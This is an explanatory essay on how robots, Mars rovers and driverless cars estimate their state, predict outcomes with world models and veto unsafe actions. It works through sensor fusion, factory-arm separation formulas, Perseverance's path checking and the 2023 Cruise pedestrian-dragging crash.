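# How robots and planning systems use world models and sensing to foresee unsafe actions

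## When a normally safe action becomes unsafe

Robots, automated vehicles and other planning systems sometimes cause harm with actions that are usually safe. Pulling over is normally cautious, but it can injure a person lying under the car, and a robot arm that lifts an open bag can spill what's inside. To prevent such harm, engineers design these systems to predict what an action would do in the current surroundings and to hold it back if the predicted result is bad. Some systems use a formula to stop a factory arm when a worker comes close, while others use neural networks to generate a video of a movement before the robot makes it.

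*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a simulated ball is pushed through a U-shaped maze with one extra block in it. Each action is a run of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The paper uses pairs of scenes in which the ball has the same position and velocity and gets the same five pushes. Only the block's position differs, which makes the action a hazard in one scene and harmless in the other.

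Whether the push is safe depends on the state, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here, that is the ball's position and velocity and the block's position. A fixed list of permitted actions ignores the state, so permitting the push lets the ball hit the block in one scene, while forbidding it needlessly keeps the ball still in the other. Adding a condition to the list, such as "push only if no block is within half a metre ahead", would probably be enough for one ball and one block.

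John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) describes the qualification problem, which is that no list of the conditions for an action's success is ever complete. In his example, a program has to know when a rowboat can be used to cross a river. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. As more conditions are added, such as McCarthy's own examples of the absence of a leak or a sea monster, the rule becomes almost impossible to apply, yet anyone can still think of another condition.

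McCarthy's remedy was to reason by default. The program assumes that the boat will work unless something prevents it, and that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. A new fact can overturn the conclusion, so once the program learns of the leak, it no longer counts the boat as usable. In ordinary logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion, so McCarthy needed a new rule of inference. For the ball, the default would be that the push is safe unless something stands in the way. This is sensible, but whether the conclusion is right depends on whether the block is among the facts at hand, as McCarthy acknowledged. He also doubted that probabilities would help, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of the sea monster, so they never give it a probability.

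### The loop

McCarthy allowed for a more cautious program, one that looks for further facts after it has made its plan. A machine with sensors can do this continually, and it can compute consequences instead of looking them up. Its work then falls into a loop of five steps:

1. Sense. Cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), touch sensors and joint sensors deliver raw readings.
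2. Estimate. Software turns the readings, together with what it has kept in memory, into a state estimate: the system's best account of how things are now. Combining the readings of several sensors into one estimate is sensor fusion.
3. Predict. A world model takes the present state and an action and predicts what happens next. Repeating the step for a sequence of actions gives a rollout, a predicted sequence of future states.
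4. Judge. The system checks the rollout against the states that it has to avoid.
5. Act. The machine carries out the action or, if the judgement went against it, a backup action such as stopping or retreating.

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as the ball touching the block. The unsafe set includes these states and also those from which failure can no longer be avoided, such as the ball rolling at the block too fast to brake. A check for the failure set alone detects the harm only after it has happened, so the system has to check for the unsafe set. For a ball or a factory arm, that set follows from the stopping distance, but for most other tasks someone has to compute it or a network has to learn it.

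Prediction makes McCarthy's list much shorter, because a model of rolling balls and solid blocks needs no separate rule for each place a block might stand. But the qualification problem remains, because the model must still include every relevant object. A model with no variable for the block predicts that the ball will roll freely in both scenes.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the safety of world models, divides the same process into six stages. The first five match the steps above fairly closely. The sixth is feedback, in which the outcome of an action goes into logs, memory and later training, so an error can persist. The survey's central claim, drawn from 163 works, is that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe. In its hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. The state estimate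 loses the obstacle, so the world model predicts a clear path. That prediction is correct for the scene the model received, so a test of the model alone would find little wrong. The planner then picks that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

### Two kinds of world model and two ways to use one

A physics-based world model consists of equations written by an engineer, for instance to describe how a wheel grips or how an arm brakes. A learned world model is usually a neural network trained on recorded examples. Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, study only learned models, but the wider sense of "world model" covers both. An engineer can read and check the assumptions behind the equations, such as the friction of the ground, and the equations give wrong predictions when an assumption is wrong. A learned model can cover things for which nobody has good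 equations, but its assumptions are implicit in its training data. When a situation is out of distribution, meaning unlike those data, the network still produces a prediction, which may look no different from a good one.

Many learned models also compress sensor data into a latent state, a compact list of numbers, and predict how that list will change. Compression reduces the computation needed for prediction but makes it hard to tell what information the list has kept. In the maze experiment, one such list contained no information about the block.

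Learned world models go back to 1990. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber coupled two recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. One modelled the environment and the other controlled the agent. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), Thrun, Möller and Linden ran a plan through a chain of copies of a learned model and adjusted the plan step by step to raise the predicted reward. They tried this on a robot task and on balancing a pole. The idea returned to prominence in 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside an environment generated by its own world model, then moved it back to the real environment, which was itself a video game. Later systems planned directly from camera images, and some learned on physical robots. Current models can generate interactive video scenes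 in real time. Some researchers have also merged the world model with the policy, the network that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. The resulting world-action model generates both the movements and a prediction of how the scene will change.

A planner uses a world model to choose. It tries out many candidate actions in the model and executes the one with the best predicted outcome. A safety filter uses a model to veto. Some other component proposes an action, and the filter checks that one action and replaces it with the backup action when the predicted outcome is unsafe. (Engineers also use world models further from the moment of action, to train a policy on imagined rollouts or to test a finished policy in simulation.)

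The difference between choosing actions and vetoing them matters most when the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner comparing hundreds of candidates tends to choose those whose outcomes the model overrates, because it picks the ones with the best predicted outcomes. A filter doesn't search for the best candidate, but if it uses the planner's model, it makes the same errors and will allow an unsafe action that the planner mistook for safe.

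Filters can also make false refusals, meaning they block safe actions. Engineers describe a filter with many false refusals as conservative. A filter that blocked every action would let no harm through, but the robot could do nothing. Any measurement of how much harm a filter prevents should therefore include how many safe actions it blocks.

### What goes into a state estimate

Every later step relies on the state estimate without checking it. To see how a system forms this estimate, suppose a camera measures the distance to an obstacle as 10 m and a lidar measures it as 9 m. The typical error (standard deviation) is 2 m for the camera and 0.5 m for the lidar.

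Taking the midpoint, 9.5 m, is a poor idea: its typical error is about 1.03 m, twice that of the lidar alone. Ignoring the camera gives 9 m with an error of 0.5 m. It is possible to do slightly better than that. The method is to weight each reading by the inverse of its variance, the variance being the square of the typical error:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{10/2^2 + 9/0.5^2}{1/2^2 + 1/0.5^2} = \frac{2.5 + 36}{0.25 + 4} \approx 9.06 \text{ m}$$

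$$\hat{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.25 + 4}} \approx 0.49 \text{ m}$$

The camera gets about 6% of the weight and the lidar 94%. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) proves that no other weighted average of the two readings has a smaller error. The proof requires the errors to be uncorrelated, but they don't have to follow a bell curve. The method also assumes that neither sensor is systematically wrong.

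Those conditions are where fusion goes wrong in practice, I would say the more so because the formula gives no warning.

 

Suppose spray from a wet road pushes both readings in the same direction, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The same weights then give a true error of about 0.54 m, which is worse than the lidar alone, but the formula still gives 0.49 m. If a lidar always reads a metre too long, averaging more of its readings only makes the system more confident in the wrong distance.

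The same arithmetic lets a system use its memory. The Kalman filter, invented by Rudolf Kálmán in 1960 and still a standard method of state estimation, predicts where things should be now from where they were a moment ago, then combines that prediction with the new measurement. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the filter treats the prediction and the measurement as two sources, each with its own uncertainty. So the system already uses a world model when it estimates the current state, before it predicts what will happen next. The filter can also infer quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as speed from a series of positions.

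Memory matters most when an object disappears from view. A system with memory keeps the object in its state estimate by relying on prediction alone, though the prediction becomes less certain with every step. Software that builds its estimate only from current readings drops the object as soon as the sensors lose it, so the world model predicts a future without it.

### One whole loop: a factory arm and a person

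A factory arm that works near people goes through all five steps using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. In this method, called speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows or stops so that a person can never reach it while it is moving. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026), the 2025 edition of the ISO 10218-2 standard absorbed that specification and put the distance formulas into a binding annex.

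Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the protective separation distance as a sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed the specification assumes when the person's actual speed isn't measured. The arm is moving towards the person at 1 m/s. It takes 0.1 s to react, then brakes at a constant rate and stops 0.3 s later.

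| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's walking while the arm reacts and brakes: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | The arm's travel before it reacts: 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | The arm's travel while braking: ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.10 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand or foot can reach into the sensing field before detection | left at 0 |
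| $Z_r$ | Error in the arm's own position | left at 0 |
| $S_p$ | Sum | 0.99 m |

When the person is 1.5 m away, the controller combines the sensor's distance reading with the arm's speed to estimate the current state. The formula then serves as a very small world model. It predicts that the person and the arm will together cover 0.89 m before the arm stops, leaving about 0.6 m between them, so the arm may keep moving. But the gap shrinks by 2.6 m every second, so about 0.2 s later it reaches 0.99 m and the arm has to begin to stop.

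The same motion is unsafe when the person is 0.8 m away. Even if the arm starts to stop at once, the person reaches it after about 0.35 s, while the arm is still moving at roughly 0.18 m/s. The failure set here is contact with a moving arm. If stopping is the only backup action, the unsafe set begins at 0.89 m, and the remaining 0.10 m is the allowance for sensor error.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. Suppose the sensor in this example reads 0.2 m too long. If the person is 1.5 m away, the error changes nothing, because the arm is allowed to move at both the true and the measured distance. If the person is 0.9 m away, the sensor reads 1.1 m and the arm keeps moving when it should stop. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical when it changes a safety-relevant decision, as it does here. A model with a small average error can still make its few large errors in cases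 where they are decision-critical.

The distance is particular to the machine and the task. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*

One 2026 paper assumes a hand that moves at 0.8 m/s and a small robot arm that moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 s and stops in 0.15 s. If the arm brakes evenly, the separation needed between them is about 0.35 m, including allowances of 0.08 m for intrusion and 0.04 m for measurement errors.

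The arm can also slow down instead of stopping. Solving the formula for the arm's speed gives the highest speed allowed at a given distance, which is about 0.78 m/s for the person at 0.8 m, assuming the same braking strength. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at its normal speed while both are empty, slows in proportion as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field.

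Nearly two thirds of the 0.99 m allows for the person walking toward the arm, which the simplest version of the rule assumes rather than measures. That distance is too short if the person is running. At 3 m/s they cover 1.2 m during the stop, so the arm would have to start braking at 1.55 m. Far more often the distance is longer than necessary, since most people near a robot are standing still or walking past it.

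Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, measured how much the strictness of the classical rule slows a robot arm. In a 15,000-second simulation, an arm following the rule averaged 15% of its intended speed and finished 41 laps of its task. Their filter uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the person and the arm during the stop, and it repeats the prediction 500 times a second. With one version of the filter, the arm finished 994 laps. Better prediction accounts for only part of that gain, because this version also let the arm swerve around the person, which the classical arm could not do. An arm that swerves off its path can hit something else. A second version, which slows the arm along its path and keeps it close to that path, cut the average deviation by 63%.

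A more detailed state estimate can also keep a robot from slowing unnecessarily. Himmelsbach and colleagues observe that the usual sensors register an object at a certain distance without identifying it, so an arm slows for a driverless cart as it would for a person. They propose using thermal cameras, which detected a person at up to 4 m in their measurements, to tell the two apart, and allowing carts to come closer. But if such a system mistakes a person for a cart, the arm keeps moving when it should stop.

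The formula also has no term for what the arm is carrying, so it gives the same 0.99 m for a cardboard box and a ladle of molten metal. The ladle is a semantic hazard, which a system can recognise only by knowing what things are, not from their shape and motion alone. The scope of ISO 10218-2 excludes hazards from such loads and hazards that arise where the public has access (ISO, 2025).

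## A Mars rover that tests a path against a physical model

Unlike the factory arm's world model, which needs only a distance and a few speeds, a Mars rover's must include the shape of the ground under its six wheels, because driving forward one metre may be harmless on gravel but may tip the rover or scrape its underside among boulders. NASA's Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, checks for these dangers on board. Nobody can repair it if it is damaged, and a signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach it, which is too long for anyone to steer it by hand or stop it in time.

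Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, describe the checking algorithm, which they developed for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The algorithm may reject a safe path, but it must never approve an unsafe one. If it rejects too many safe paths, however, the rover has nowhere to go. Earlier rovers had this problem with a program called GESTALT, which treated the rover as a disk wide enough to cover it at any heading and kept every obstacle outside the disk. The rover therefore never straddled a rock, even one that would pass well below its belly. McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, put the chance of finding a 100 m path this way at close to zero once rocks cover 15% of the ground. Orbital images suggested that rocks cover up to 15–20% of the ground in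 Jezero crater, where Perseverance landed.

### How the rover checks a path

Two cameras on the rover photograph the ground from slightly different positions. Nearer rocks shift more between the two pictures, and the software uses this shift to compute a 3D position for most pixels. It sorts these points into a grid around the rover and gives each cell the average height of its points. This height map and the rover's position and tilt make up the state estimate.

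A planner called ENav then compares routes across the map (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, 2020). The rover can't steer while it drives, so each candidate path is a turn on the spot followed by two three-metre arcs. With 14 possible turns and 11 curvatures for each arc, there are 1,694 paths. ENav ranks them by driving time and terrain, then works down the ranking with the approximate clearance evaluation (ACE), which checks the rover's position and heading every 25 cm along a path. ENav picks the best path that has passed. The rover drives only the first metre or so and photographs the ground again, then ENav repeats the process.

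ACE is thus a safety filter inside a planner. If no path passes its check, the rover's backup action is to stop and leave the problem to people on Earth.

For each position and heading, ACE goes through four steps:

1. It draws a box on the map around each wheel, large enough to contain every point where that wheel could touch the ground.
2. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each box.
3. It puts these extremes through the equations of the suspension, which gives a range for each suspension angle, for the tilt of the body and for the gap between the belly and the ground.
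4. It compares the worst value in each range with a limit. It also refuses the position if the ground in any one box varies too much in height.

The third step is easiest to see for roll, the body's sideways tilt. The body hangs between two joints, one on each side, and its roll $\phi$ depends on their heights $z_L$ and $z_R$ and the distance $w$ between them:

$$\sin\phi = \frac{z_R - z_L}{w}$$

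Suppose the joints are 1.5 m apart. On a rough patch, the left joint could be 0 to 5 cm above its height on flat ground, and the right joint 0 to 20 cm above. The rover would roll furthest to the left with the right joint at its highest and the left at its lowest. The sine of the roll angle is then 0.20/1.5, so the angle is 7.7°. In the opposite case, the rover would roll 1.9° to the right. With a limit of 7°, ACE would reject this position, even though the rover might sit almost level there.

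ACE only has to check the highest and lowest height of each wheel, because raising a wheel always turns a given angle the same way, so the extreme angles come from the extreme heights. With three wheels on each side, that leaves eight combinations. For one of the suspension angles, ACE assumes that the same wheel is at its highest and lowest point at once, which is impossible. This makes the range wider than it needs to be, so the error is on the safe side.

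### Why ACE computes a bound

An exact simulation would work out how the rover settles on the ground and where each wheel touches it. There is no general formula for this, so a program has to start from a guess and improve it repeatedly, with more repetitions on complex terrain. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 MHz and spends about half its capacity on housekeeping. ACE takes the same time on any terrain, typically 10–15 ms per check on this type of processor, according to Otsu and colleagues. An ordinary PC processor takes about two millionths of a second. Checking all 1,694 paths on the rover would take about 22,000 checks and more than three minutes, so ENav ranks the paths first.

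A bound would be useful even on a faster computer, because the rover never arrives exactly where the plan puts it. Otsu and colleagues simulated a rover driving straight at a bump 20 cm high. Its left and right wheels met the bump together, so the true roll stayed at zero, and an exact simulation would have predicted zero. On real ground, one wheel would touch a little earlier or grip a little less, and the rover would lean, which ACE's range allowed for. McHenry and colleagues add that ENav enlarges the wheel boxes to allow for expected slip, and does so more towards the end of a path, where the rover's position is less certain.

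The guarantee holds only if the height map is right. Otsu and colleagues drove a test rover 130 m in total on a slope at JPL and found that its actual tilt and clearance lay inside ACE's ranges in 98.74% of samples. Errors in the camera-based heights caused the worst misses, which were 3.2° of pitch (forward or backward tilt) and 1.2 cm of clearance. When a margin of 15 mm was added to both ends of every height range, all the samples fell inside ACE's ranges. Like the allowance for sensor error in the factory arm's formula, this margin also rules out some safe ground.

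### What the caution costs

Otsu and colleagues measured how false refusals affect whole drives, though they don't give a rate for single positions. They sent a simulated rover to a goal 20 m away across flat ground scattered with rocks, using 20 random layouts for each rock density. They tried three checks: ACE, a version of GESTALT, and an exact check that would be too slow for a real rover.

| Ground covered by rock | GESTALT version | ACE | Exact check |
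|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reached the goal in 40% of runs, by paths 33% longer than a straight line | At least 95% of runs, almost no detour | All runs, almost no detour |
| 15% | No runs | At least 95% of runs, 12% longer | All runs, almost no detour |
| 20% | No runs | Far fewer runs, 33% longer | All runs, 3% longer |

The exact check always found a path, so ACE's failures at 20% must come from rejecting safe ground. Another simulated drive shows how this happens. At one point, ACE allowed for a pitch of about 10° when the true pitch was about 1°, because a large rock lay inside a wheel's box but the wheel missed it.

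In *MLNav*, Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022) tested the whole ENav planner in a more realistic simulator. ENav reached the goal in all runs on easy terrain but in only 69.9% on complex terrain. Some of that gap was due to time running out, so they trained a neural network to predict which paths ACE would pass and used the predictions to improve the ranking. On complex terrain, the average number of ACE checks fell from 377 to 283 and the success rate rose to 72.5%. ACE still checks every path before the rover drives it, so a bad prediction wastes time but can't get an unsafe path approved. This seems a sensible way to use a neural network where nobody can vouch for its training data.

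According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), a probabilistic version of ACE estimates how likely the worst case is before rejecting a path. It should block fewer safe paths, but engineers have to decide what probability of damage they will accept.

With a written model, engineers can also find the assumption behind a rejected path and change it. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that ENav at first allowed a tilt of at most 16°, a limit based on how a test rover performed in pure sand dunes. This was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor for three years. Then, for two months in spring 2024, steeper and rockier ground made autonomous driving impossible. A team used simulations to justify a higher limit and made other changes. By December 2025 the rover had driven about 42 km, three quarters of it in the mode where it finds its own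 way around obstacles.

### Checks on Earth and two routes planned by Claude

ENav plans only a few metres ahead. People on Earth choose the overall route and send the rover a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart. They have more computing power than the rover, so they can simulate how it would settle on the terrain before they send the commands.

In December 2025 JPL had Claude, an Anthropic language model that can also analyse images, choose the waypoints. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and lay out a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised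 and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also projected the rover's positions and checked the route for hazards.

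The rover drivers made only minor changes to the route. They divided it more finely in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, because photographs taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. Neither account attributes this correction to the simulator. Two successful drives are also too few to show how often such routes would fail. The risk was limited because Perseverance's own software can steer around obstacles between waypoints, but that software helps only with dangers that appear in the height map.

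### Spirit and the ground that gave way

Spirit, a rover that reached Mars in 2004, got stuck in soft sand that a height map would not have shown. In April 2009 it was driving backwards and dragging a failed front wheel when it broke through a crust into the sand, according to JPL's *Tracks in, Path out?* (2009). In JPL's *Free Spirit* (2009), the rover driver Scott Maxwell compared the accident to a skater falling through the ice on a pond. By early May, Spirit's five working wheels had sunk about halfway into the ground. A darker layer had hidden the soft soil at the site, called Troy, which NASA described as inconspicuous from a distance.

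JPL sank a test rover in a bed of soft soil to work out how to free Spirit. The attempts on Mars failed, and ten months after the accident NASA announced that Spirit would probably stay at Troy permanently.

Spirit's cameras could measure the shape of the crust but not how much weight it would bear. ACE, which came years later, would very likely have rated the same ground safe, since its equations assume that the wheels stay on the surface in the height map. Otsu and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious estimate may have to include sinkage, slip and deformation of the ground, depending on where the rover is.

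Allowing for sinkage everywhere would make the rover reject a lot of firm ground. If either joint in the earlier example could also drop by 10 cm, the worst roll would rise from 7.7° to 11.5°. Even this allowance wouldn't have been enough for Spirit, whose main trouble was that its wheels lost their grip. None of ACE's limits concerns grip. This is another case of McCarthy's qualification problem, which correct bounds on the model's variables don't solve.

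Curiosity, which landed in 2012, had a similar problem with less serious results. Small, sharp rocks made holes in its wheels, and a project engineer told NASA that the automatic navigation didn't avoid such rocks. A rock can be low enough to drive over and still sharp enough to damage a wheel. Perseverance has sturdier wheels, and its human planners can also mark areas on the map that it must not enter, including for reasons missing from the model.

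### Slip

Although the cameras can't measure the strength of the ground, the rover can measure one of its effects. Slip is the share of a commanded movement that the rover fails to make:

$$\text{slip} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance travelled}}{\text{distance commanded}}$$

If the wheels turn far enough to drive 10 m but the rover advances only 4 m, the slip is 1 − 4/10 = 60%. At 100% slip, the wheels spin and the rover does not move.

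Counting wheel turns gives only the distance the rover was commanded to travel. Perseverance measures the distance it actually travelled with visual odometry, which finds the same ground features in stereo pictures taken before and after a movement and calculates how the cameras moved. The rover can therefore measure slip only after its wheels have turned on that ground. Perseverance also processes its pictures while driving, so each result describes where it was at the start of its current movement.

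Before a movement, ENav predicts slip from the slope. Slope was a poor guide in autumn 2024, when Perseverance began to climb out of Jezero crater. Maimone and colleagues write that one hill with a 15–20° slope looked like ground that earlier drives had crossed easily, so the team expected a simple climb. The soil was much looser than it looked, and many drives stopped early because slip exceeded its limit. The drivers found a way up along the northern side, where rocks showed through the sand. The team gave up on reaching another site because slip there was above 94%, so a command to drive 10 m would have moved the rover less than 60 cm.

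A model could use measured slip to correct its next prediction, and a learned model might detect signs of loose soil that nobody has an equation for. But the soil's appearance on that hill misled experienced people, so a model trained on the earlier drives could easily have made the same mistake.

Stopping the rover at a slip limit works when it loses grip gradually and can still back out. But a crust may hold until it breaks, in which case the first high slip reading comes when the rover is already in the unsafe set.

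### Ingenuity and ground without features

Like visual odometry, the navigation system of Ingenuity, a small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, needed pebbles or other surface features to follow. Its software estimated the helicopter's motion by tracking these features with a downward-facing camera. JPL had designed the system for flat, pebbly ground and a few flights. On its 72nd flight, in January 2024, Ingenuity was above steep sand ripples with very little texture, and the landing severely damaged its rotor blades. JPL thinks the most likely cause was too little surface texture for the navigation system to track, though the available data allow other explanations. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's former chief pilot, said in a briefing reported by SpaceNews that steep local slopes may also have contributed.

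At Troy, the model had no variable for the strength of the ground. Ingenuity's software had a variable for the helicopter's motion, but the camera could no longer supply a good value for it. A better prediction of the flight would have helped little because it would have started from the wrong speed.

Perseverance lost its visual odometry in the same way later that year, on a bland stretch of 75 m near the crater rim. Visual odometry failed 34 times there, which is 42% of all its failures in the mission up to December 2025. Unlike a helicopter, the rover could stop when this happened, and it did so on the first two drives. For the third, the planners switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. According to Maimone and colleagues, the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 m without advancing.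 The planners assumed that the ground would be firm enough because the soil had been firm on the earlier drives.

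## The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

When Perseverance finds no safe path, it stops and waits for people on Earth, which causes few problems on Mars. A driverless taxi that stops in a city street blocks a lane and sometimes gets in the way of a fire engine. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, therefore also programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions. On 2 October 2023, one of these cars hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. The crash left her seriously injured.

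A car pulls over like this to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. California's rules define this as a low-risk condition that an automated vehicle falls back to when, for example, its driving system fails. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk may not actually be minimal. The term means only that the vehicle has come to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash, and some other action might carry less risk.

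Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released together, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's analysis. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith criticises these redactions in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* and adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman used the same documents and reached harsher conclusions.

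### The crash in seconds

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. After the light turned green, the woman started across the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

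| Time | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 s | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise software loses her track, then finds her only intermittently | |
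| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts to wheel slip | |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop | |
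| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest | 0 mph |

The sensors worked well at first. The software tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute, and a camera recorded the Nissan hitting her.

Prediction was the first step to fail. A neural network predicted a path for each road user, and the planner checked whether any of these paths conflicted with the car's own. By the time the woman stood in the next lane, her predicted path did not conflict with the car's. Exponent found that the system never considered a collision between her and the Nissan, although their predicted paths had been consistent with one for almost two seconds before it happened. The planner had the predictions it needed to foresee a collision next to the car, but it checked only for collisions involving the car itself.

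### How a tracker loses a person

The software then lost track of her. Cruise hasn't published how its tracker worked, but many trackers follow a similar procedure, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immortal Tracker*, describe. It repeats these steps for every frame of sensor data:

1. A detector draws a box around each object it finds.
2. A Kalman filter predicts where the box of each object already on the list should be by now.
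3. The tracker pairs the new boxes with the predicted ones, usually by how much they overlap. This step is called data association.
4. Each pair updates an existing track. A new box without a partner starts a new track.

When no new detection matches an existing track, the object may have left the scene or the detector may have missed it. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) describes the usual compromise, which is to continue the track on prediction alone for a fixed number of frames and then delete it. The limit is typically less than five frames, so at ten frames per second the tracker deletes the track of a person hidden for half a second.

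Sudden motion can break the pairing even when the person is in plain view. When the Nissan hit the woman, the software estimated her speed at 2.6 mph, so a simple filter would predict that she would move 12 cm in the next tenth of a second. Someone carried on the bonnet at 21.7 mph moves 97 cm in that time. If her box is half a metre wide, the predicted box and the new one don't overlap, and the tracker treats them as different objects. It can start a new track, but only if the detector recognises a person tumbling over a car roof, which few training examples are likely to show. This is a plausible but unproven account of what happened in the Cruise car.

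Deleting tracks too early is a common fault. Wang, Chen and colleagues examined a leading tracker that had given 2,891 vehicles a new identity by mistake, and early deletion explained all but one of these errors. When they never deleted a track, the number of errors fell to 114. *SimpleTrack* (2021) reduced the problem in another way, but early deletion still caused 72% of the remaining identity errors for pedestrians.

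However, a longer memory inside the tracker doesn't necessarily help the planner. The tracker that never deletes anything still outputs only the objects it has matched in the current frame, because outputting the others would produce false detections.

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also passes hidden road users to the planner. In the public driving dataset it uses, about 30% of road users are invisible to the sensors at any moment. The standard scoring counts a correctly remembered but hidden pedestrian as a false detection, which encourages developers to build systems that forget. The BeyondSight system raised the detection score for hidden road users from 0 to 0.249 out of 1, which is still low, and its planned paths came slightly closer to those of the human drivers. The test covers only fairly steady motion, not abrupt hidden movements such as a fall from a moving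 car.

Remembered positions can also be wrong. *iSEE* (2026), which learns to remember objects, sometimes moves a hidden object's remembered position the wrong way or leaves it fixed while the real object moves. It seems better for the state estimate to record separately that somebody is nearby and the region where they might be. The region can then grow while the estimate still records that somebody is there.

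The sensors' failure to find a person is evidence of absence only in places they can see. Suppose someone has just vanished close to a car. The software gives a 50% chance that they are in front of it, 45% that they are beside it and 5% that they are underneath. The sensors would find a person 90% of the time in the first two places and never underneath, and they find nobody. The chance that the person is underneath is now

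$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 34\%$$

These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. Looking everywhere else and finding nobody makes it more likely that the person is under the car, but deleting the track treats that chance as zero.

### A raised leg and a wrong map

The lidars on the Cruise car had such a blind zone close to the car's body. Just before the impact, they could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The collision detection system used the latest tracking data to locate the impact on the car. Those data placed her at the side, so the system recorded a side impact.

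The software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it chose the wrong backup action. After a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, it had to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software calculated that it still had to move over. Exponent calls the error about the impact side the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor.

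Cruise's collision rules treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, the category that includes pedestrians. The software therefore responded as it would have if it had recognised the woman as a person, and started driving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman calls this a poor approach to system-level safety, regardless of what the tracker did.

More evidence came in over the next few seconds. The anti-lock brakes reacted when the front wheel ran over her. A wide-angle camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car stopped, and the software briefly detected the legs without classifying or tracking them. Then the traction control reacted because her body was resisting the car's motion.

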